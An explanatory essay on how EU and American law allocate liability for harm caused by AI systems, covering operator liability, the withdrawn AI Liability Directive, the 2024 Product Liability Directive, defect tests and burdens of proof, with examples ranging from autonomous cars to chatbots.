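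Courts could use the producer's instructions to decide what supervision was necessary. But producers may respond with long lists of warnings that users don't read. Buiten and colleagues therefore proposed "autonomy labels", similar to the EU's energy labels, to tell buyers how much supervision a product needs. But they warned that if a higher label increases the producer's liability, the producer may prefer to sell a half-autonomous product even when a fully autonomous one would be safer.

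They found the case for strict operator liability weaker. Lawyers have compared AI systems to children, animals and employees, because parents, owners and employers sometimes have to pay for the harm these cause. Owners are strictly liable for animals that remain dangerous even when the owner is careful. Many AI systems reduce danger, so the comparison does not justify a general rule of strict liability for operators. The comparison with employees is better, because a company that uses AI, like an employer, exposes others to the risks of work done on its behalf. But unlike an employer, who can usually control an employee, an operator may have little control over what an AI system does.

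Strict liability would also change some national systems much more than others. French law already makes the keeper of a thing strictly liable for harm it causes, while Germany relies mainly on fault. Buiten and colleagues recommended considering strict liability only for particular sectors or uses, preferably within existing sector rules. Its advantages there are that it compensates people even when supervision could not have prevented the harm, and saves them the cost of proving fault. National courts are also likely to apply it more uniformly.

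Elsewhere, lawmakers could make fault-based claims easier to prove by lowering the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be, or by presuming fault or causation unless the operator proves otherwise. The authors thought a presumption that covered causation might suit victims even better than strict liability, because victims must normally prove causation under both regimes. For AI in healthcare, they considered it prudent to reverse the burden of proof. But a presumption still requires the law to define the operator's duty, which becomes harder as the system needs less supervision.

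### Rival plans for operators

The European Parliament went further in its resolution of October 2020, proposing strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of listed high-risk systems, with a review of the list at least every six months. For all other AI systems, it would have presumed the operator was at fault. Operators included those who define a system's features and provide its data and continuing support, so the same rules would have covered some producers.

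The resolution's approach to ordinary AI is close to one of the options that Buiten and colleagues discussed. They disagreed with it mainly over the general list, for the reasons they gave against any such category. The resolution would also have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. A cap makes insurance easier to price, but by the logic of their model, an operator that expects to cause more harm than the cap has too little reason to prevent that harm.

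The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, wanted broader strict liability. Its *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) recommended strict liability for high-risk systems and for general-purpose AI, with a reversed burden of proof for everything else. Strict liability for all general-purpose AI avoids having to classify these models by use, but it would apply the same rule to a model that drafts letters and one that controls machinery.

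Li, Faure and Havu (2022), who also used law and economics in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, argued that AI will not be fully autonomous in the foreseeable future, so liability rules still have to give the people involved good incentives. This supports keeping operators liable, but it isn't enough by itself to choose between fault and strict liability.

In *The European AI liability directives* (2023), the German law professor Philipp Hacker objected to the EU dividing AI liability between two directives. He called the contrast between a strict and a fault-based directive fictional and wanted one regulation to harmonise AI liability fully. Buiten and colleagues preferred to harmonise only in sectors that already have EU safety rules, so that countries could learn from one another's solutions and keep their own tort law coherent. Hacker's plan would protect victims more equally, but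 a mistake in the common rule would affect every member state.

Hacker did agree with Buiten and Pullen that the AI Act's high-risk category is a poor guide to liability. He thinks it mixes risks to society with risks to individuals. On a University of Oxford law blog, Hacker (2023) also asked for liability rules that expressly cover discrimination, a harm that a model built around accidents can easily leave out.

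### The AI Liability Directive and what its withdrawal leaves

In its proposed AI Liability Directive, which also covered claims against operators, the Commission chose to ease the burden of proof rather than impose strict liability. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2023), the directive's two main tools were court orders to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and a rebuttable presumption of causation.

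To obtain a disclosure order, a claimant had to make the claim plausible, and the court could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure. If the defendant refused to comply, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. *AI Liability* (2024), a brief from the German think tank cep, also describes this rule. The presumption of causation covered only part of the causal chain. Under the European Commission's *EU AI Liability Directive*, the claimant still had to prove a fault and show that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage. The court could then presume that the fault had influenced the system if this was reasonably likely.

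A hospital patient could have benefited from this if the hospital had ignored the instructions for a high-risk diagnostic system, which then missed a tumour. The patient could have asked for the system's records and would not have had to explain how the hospital's mistake affected the software. The neighbour of the robot vacuum's owner would have gained much less, because the disclosure rule did not cover ordinary household robots and the presumption applied to private users only if they had interfered with the system's operation or failed to set conditions that they were required and able to set.

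The proposal partly matched the authors' recommendations. It made proof easier and left strict operator liability for a later review, but it applied to AI in general, whereas they had wanted to harmonise sector by sector. It also presumed fault only when a defendant withheld evidence, so it did little about the first of their three gaps. The harmonisation was limited, since member states could have adopted rules more favourable to victims, as cep noted. The Commission argued that without EU action, some countries would adapt their own laws and companies would face different rules in each.

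Since the withdrawal, national law has determined who must prove an operator's fault, how convincing the evidence must be and what the operator must disclose. If a robot lawnmower injures a neighbour's child, its keeper may have to pay without proof of fault in France, while in Germany the claimant will generally need to show that the owner was careless. Someone hit by a self-driving car is in a better position, because most countries impose strict liability for driving and EU law requires motor insurance.

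Countries can still ease the burden of proof, and their courts have done so in other fields. This leaves room for the national experiments that Buiten and colleagues valued, but does not guarantee the easier proof that they had discussed as an alternative to strict liability. The new PLD makes claims against producers easier, so where national law offers no similar help against operators, victims have a reason to sue the producer even if the operator could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

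## When is an AI system a defective product?

In EU product liability law, the definition of "defect" largely determines whether the rule works more like strict liability or negligence. In *Product liability for defective AI* (2024), Buiten wrote that economists had paid too little attention to this definition because they usually compare pure strict liability with pure negligence. She argued that the standard for a defect should depend on how much the producer and the user can each control a risk and how much each knows about it.

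Buyers' knowledge matters because they reward safety only if they can judge the risk. Many buyers of AI products lack the experience to do so, and a company that makes its robot lawnmower safer may therefore not sell more mowers. Liability gives the company another reason to spend money on safety.

### Seven sources of harm

Buiten distinguished seven ways a product can lead to harm and matched each with a liability standard. She drew largely on work by the American scholars William Landes and Richard Posner.

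| Source of harm | Who can best limit it | Producer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Production flaw in individual items | Producer, through inspection | Strict |
| Significant risk of ordinary use that buyers cannot easily see | Producer, through safety work and a price that reflects the risk | Strict |
| Design that makes a whole product line more dangerous | Producer and user | Similar to negligence |
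| Danger that buyers recognise, as with a gun | User, by not buying it or using it less | None |
| Occasional minor accidents, with no safer alternative | User | None |
| Wear and tear, as with tyres | User, through replacement | None |
| Misuse | Usually the user | None, unless the producer could foresee the misuse and prevent it cheaply |

Strict liability for a production flaw makes sense even if no existing inspection would have caught the flaw, because it gives the producer a reason to develop better inspections. Until then, liability raises the product's price, which moves buyers towards safer products. Buiten applied the same reasoning to parts from other companies, which matters for AI because one product may combine several companies' data, algorithms and testing. For designs, she preferred a standard closer to negligence because users can sometimes prevent harm more easily than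 producers. For example, a car owner can often prevent an accident more easily by driving carefully than the producer can by redesigning the car.

AI is hard to place in this table. Even a well-tested driving system will make rare errors that its owner cannot foresee. These errors are a hidden risk of ordinary use, which calls for strict liability, but they also come from the design, which calls for something like negligence. Buiten mostly treated AI failures as design defects. She was also wary of strict liability for a technology that may be safer than human decisions. She cited a model by the economists Herbert Dawid and Gerd Muehlheusser in which stricter liability for a monopoly producer of self-driving cars can slow both the spread of the cars and the overall improvement in their safety.

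### Two tests applied to one crash

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry's trailer against a bright sky. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars, drivers would injure 200 people a year without an assistance system and 120 with it. The system is safer on average, but someone it injured in a similar crash today would be the victim of an error that almost any attentive driver would have avoided.

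Under the EU's consumer-expectation test, the court asks how much safety the public is entitled to expect. The victim can argue that people are entitled to expect a car to detect a lorry across the road. The producer can reply that its system is safer than an ordinary driver. That reply isn't conclusive, because courts have sometimes held that the public was entitled to more safety than a product statistically provided.

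Under the American risk-utility test, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Suppose that an extra radar sensor would cost €10 million a year across the fleet and prevent €15 million of harm. Leaving it out looks like a design defect. But if the radar also caused false alarms and sudden braking that did €8 million of harm, it would prevent a net €7 million of harm, less than it costs, and the design without it would pass. Buiten made the general point that a change that prevents one kind of accident may cause another. American courts also consider how useful the product is, whether the user could have avoided the danger, and whether the producer could spread the loss through prices or insurance.

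Buiten thought the risk-utility test better suited to AI, because the court can examine how thoroughly a company tested its system and how severe an error would be. But she thought the test does not help the victim if nobody can name a safer design, and regulators may then have to ban the system until a safer one exists. The preprint, *Product Liability for Defective AI* (Buiten, 2023), explicitly proposed a risk-utility test based on the design of the AI. The published article's abstract omits that proposal, and the article's conclusion relies more on regulation and certification.

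In practice the two tests overlap. Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues examined how national courts took risks and benefits into account under the 1985 directive, and described a long debate over whether courts were allowed to do so. The new directive hasn't ended that debate, which is likely to continue until the Court of Justice decides, according to *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper from the European Law Institute, a Vienna-based association of lawyers.

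American law is also less uniform than the comparison suggests. According to the European Law Institute, most states follow an older restatement of the law with strict product liability, and the newer one, which is closer to negligence, has not been widely accepted. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, a post on the American Law Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, criticises the newer restatement for discarding the consumer-expectation test. This argument would bring American law closer to the European approach, which Buiten wanted to make more like the American one.

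### Why AI defects are hard to define

In their 2021 report and again in their 2022 working paper, Buiten and colleagues wrote that AI shifts control from users to producers, and that this justifies more liability for producers. In 2024, Buiten was less sure that producers gain the control that users lose, because producers cannot foresee every response of a system that works out its own rules. She therefore wanted producers and users to share responsibility, with producers answering for development and testing.

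This is more a change of emphasis than a contradiction. The producer does not decide that the car should ignore the lorry, but it does choose the training data, the tests and the release date. Liability can influence those choices even if it cannot influence the system's individual decisions. Some accidents should therefore be expected because the producer lacks full control, but that is a weak reason to excuse it from paying for them.

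AI also makes manufacturing defects less common relative to design defects, since all copies of a system normally run the same software. In the United States, this means many claimants face the design-defect rule, which resembles negligence and carries a heavier burden of proof, instead of the nearly strict rule for manufacturing defects. The design-defect rule may also discourage safety research, because a company that investigates a better algorithm and rejects it as too expensive has created evidence that an alternative existed.

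Herbosch would avoid part of this problem by classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This is convincing if the data depart from the producer's plan, for example because contractors labelled cyclists as road signs. It is harder to defend if the company deliberately collected only daytime footage, since the product turned out as intended. This classification matters less in the EU, where one test covers all defects.

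Another difficulty is that the public misjudges how safe AI is. Some people trust it too much, like the lawyer who used ChatGPT without checking the results. AI errors can also differ from human ones, as in the lorry crash. If courts followed actual public opinion, they would hold a distrusted new technology to a low standard and an overrated one to a very high standard. The directive limits this problem by requiring courts to assess objectively what the public is *entitled* to expect. But judges still need some basis for that assessment, and there is little experience with most AI products.

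Excessive trust also makes it harder to distinguish use from misuse. Plaintiffs suing Tesla, for example, have argued that its system should have alerted an inattentive driver. Names such as "Autopilot" can add to that trust. Buiten wanted courts to examine whether the producer had made supervision easy through its interface, warnings and marketing. Users who knew the risks and ignored clear instructions would bear the loss. She also warned against letting producers escape liability merely because a user could have overridden the system. Requiring unnecessary supervision also makes a system less useful, since a doctor who must recheck every result saves little time.

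The directive largely follows this approach. Under its recitals, which explain the articles, foreseeable use includes a machine user's foreseeable lack of concentration, and a producer cannot make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable danger. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

### One error or the overall failure rate?

Buiten and colleagues considered treating every injury caused by a fully autonomous system as the result of a defect. They rejected the idea, partly because producers would stop describing their products as fully autonomous and operators would have too little reason to be careful. They suggested asking instead what error rate is acceptable across all systems that run the same algorithm.

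They also advised against comparing an AI system with a careful person in the same situation. A court judges a driver by one decision, but it has to judge a producer by the programming of a whole series of cars. A system may make mistakes that no person would make and still cause far fewer accidents. In the lorry example, the system seems defective if judged by the single error, but good if judged by the fall from 200 injuries to 120.

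A failure rate means little without a benchmark. The German law professor Gerhard Wagner, whom the report cites, pointed out that comparing algorithms with one another could make all but the safest defective. Under the directive, however, a product is not defective just because a better one exists. Human performance could be a minimum standard, but it becomes too lenient once most systems are better than people.

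An overall rate can also hide a failure that is easy to fix. Suppose that 15 of the 120 injuries involve pale vehicles in bright light, and that a cheap software change would prevent them. The system would still be much safer than human drivers, but its producer would have left out a precaution worth taking. A court should look at both the overall rate and the rate under the conditions of the accident, and ask how much it would cost to improve the latter. The same check would reveal a system that performs well on average but badly for one group of people.

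The directive doesn't mention failure rates, but one recital allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice applied this principle to pacemakers in 2015. The European Law Institute adds that a claimant need not identify faulty code, since the court can judge the software by how it behaves. It also warns that some errors are almost unavoidable in software, and that harm alone doesn't prove a defect.

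### The 2021 recommendations and the new directive

The 2021 report recommended several changes to product liability law. They can be compared with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024).

| Recommendation in 2021 | Final directive | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Treat software as a product | Article 4 includes software, and the recitals extend this to cloud services. Article 2 exempts non-commercial open-source software. | Close |
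| Consider liability for missing safety updates, within clear limits | Under Article 11, producers cannot excuse a missing safety update if supplying it was within their control. | Close, but with no fixed update period |
| Clarify "defect", possibly through an overall failure rate | Article 7 lists more circumstances, including learning after sale, but no failure rate. | Partial |
| Make proof easier without reversing the burden | Articles 9 and 10 provide for disclosure and rebuttable presumptions. | Close |
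| Clarify the defence for undiscoverable defects | Article 11 keeps it, but covers the whole period of the producer's control. | Partial |

The directive does not require producers to supply updates, as a recital expressly states. Its rule on updates only prevents a producer that could have supplied a necessary update from arguing that the defect arose after the sale. If the owner never installed an available update, the producer may avoid liability or pay less, as the report had recommended.

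Buiten and colleagues also wanted to clarify the role of companies that supply training data. The directive covers intangible components, but its recitals exclude mere information from the definition of a product, so it is uncertain whether an injured person could sue the supplier of a bad dataset. The company that trained and sold the system remains liable if the dataset made it defective.

According to Buiten's University of St.Gallen homepage, the Commission adopted many of the report's suggestions. That is fair for the proposed PLD, which covers software, takes account of the producer's control after sale and makes proof easier, though it doesn't adopt an overall failure rate. The overlap is no evidence that the report caused these changes. The report itself cites a Commission expert group and the European Parliament for some of the same ideas, and the European Law Institute believes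 its own drafts visibly inspired the proposal.

In her 2024 article on the Commission's proposal, Buiten welcomed the more objective account of public expectations and the attention to control after sale. She also approved of presuming a defect when a producer withholds evidence, because the producer knows far more about the system than the user does. She mainly criticized the Commission for keeping the consumer-expectation test without settling whether courts may weigh risks against benefits. She also thought a system's ability to learn could be used to extend or limit the producer's liability.

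The final text resolves only the question about learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. The general definition of defect is still vague, as it is in Australia, where the law also refers to the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* that Australian legislators should reconstruct the test for AI.

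### Can safety rules guide the courts?

Buiten's preferred remedy was to have courts draw on safety regulation and certification when deciding whether a product is defective. Experts would weigh the risks and costs when they set a standard, so judges would not have to start afresh in every case. Regulators could also control how companies advertise autonomy, which would make public expectations more realistic. California, for example, has restricted terms such as "Full Self-Driving".

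The final directive goes further in this direction than the proposal she reviewed. The proposal's definition, as given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), refers only to the safety the public is entitled to expect. Under the final version, a product is also defective if it lacks the safety EU or national law requires. As in the proposal, a product is presumed defective if it breaches a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A missing event log can be enough to trigger this presumption if the law required one.

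But following every safety rule does not prove that a product was safe, although breaking one counts heavily against the producer. A producer has a complete defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. This approach protects victims when a standard is too lax. It gives companies less certainty than Buiten hoped for, though she accepted that regulatory standards could offer guidance but no guarantee.

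The remedy also depends on standards, which are often late. The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, a year after the new directive does, so the first cases must rely on older rules for cars, machinery or medical devices. There may be hardly any safety rules for companion chatbots. If an outdated standard prescribes the wrong test, a producer that fails to comply must rebut the presumption even if its system is safer than the standard requires. Regulation can therefore help most in sectors that already have competent authorities and detailed standards, which is consistent with the 2021 report's preference for sector rules.

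### Proof against an opaque system

Health law scholars Mindy Duffourc and Sara Gerke objected in 2023 that victims would still be unlikely to win if the harm arose purely from an AI system's opaque reasoning. Buiten reported this criticism but thought that easier proof partly addressed it.

The directive's disclosure rules resemble those in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, but they cover all products. If a producer withholds evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. According to the recitals, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The producer can rebut each of these presumptions.

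These rules remove much of the difficulty that opacity causes, but they don't supply a standard for defectiveness. Suppose a good diagnostic system misses 5% of tumours, including one patient's. Even a system without a defect would miss some tumours, so this miss alone doesn't make a defect likely. The patient needs test results that show an excessive miss rate, perhaps among similar patients. If the results are normal, the patient will probably lose, however much the producer disclosed. Duffourc and Gerke's objection therefore remains strong for systems that everyone expects to fail sometimes.

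A claim can also fail on causation, for example if a doctor ignored other symptoms. The European Law Institute notes that national law still decides how to treat software that merely prompted a human decision. Producers also have a defence if even the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect. It is unclear how this defence fits with liability for unexpected behaviour, because a producer knows that a learning system may behave unexpectedly but perhaps could not have discovered the particular flaw.

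### Chatbots and online services

The directive covers software but not services as such, so it is uncertain whether it applies to chatbots. The European Law Institute proposes asking who uses the software, meaning who chooses it, decides when to run it, enters the input and checks the output. Under this test, a companion chatbot is a product because the person talking to it does all of these things. A passenger in a self-driving taxi does not, so the taxi company provides a service, although the car is still a product in a claim against its manufacturer.

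Information is not a product either. In one of the institute's examples, a social media user posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice and mistakenly recommends leaving it on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. A reader whose skin is irritated has no product liability claim if the platform only displays the post. But if the platform's AI system generates the recipe, the software's own function causes the harm, so its manufacturer can be liable.

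The institute expects European cases to follow those in the United States, where a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms. In another American case, parents blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide. European claimants would need to show a medically recognised injury, not just distress. National courts would then decide whether the public is entitled to expect a chatbot never to encourage suicide. That seems easier to decide than how many tumours a diagnostic system may miss, because a chatbot can be useful without ever encouraging suicide. Proving that the chatbot caused the death may be harder.

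The directive also excludes discrimination and purely financial losses, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring algorithm cannot claim compensation under it, even if the algorithm is defective.

### Strict liability for dangerous products

In *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, the legal scholar Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer proposes adding a second form of product liability that requires no defect and applies only to particularly dangerous products. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car may already have a claim against its keeper under German law, but a person injured by an autonomous machine on a building site may have none. Mayrhofer argues that the manufacturer could prevent such harm or spread its cost through insurance and prices.

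Buiten and Pullen had argued that AI does not necessarily pose the inherent dangers that justify strict liability. This is a good argument against strict liability for all AI, but a weaker one against a rule limited to dangerous machines. Buiten's own table supports strict liability for significant risks that users cannot easily see, and a building worker has even less influence over the machine's design than its buyer does. Under Mayrhofer's rule, the court would also not have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Lawmakers would instead have to define "particularly dangerous", and companies would have a reason to contest that definition in court.
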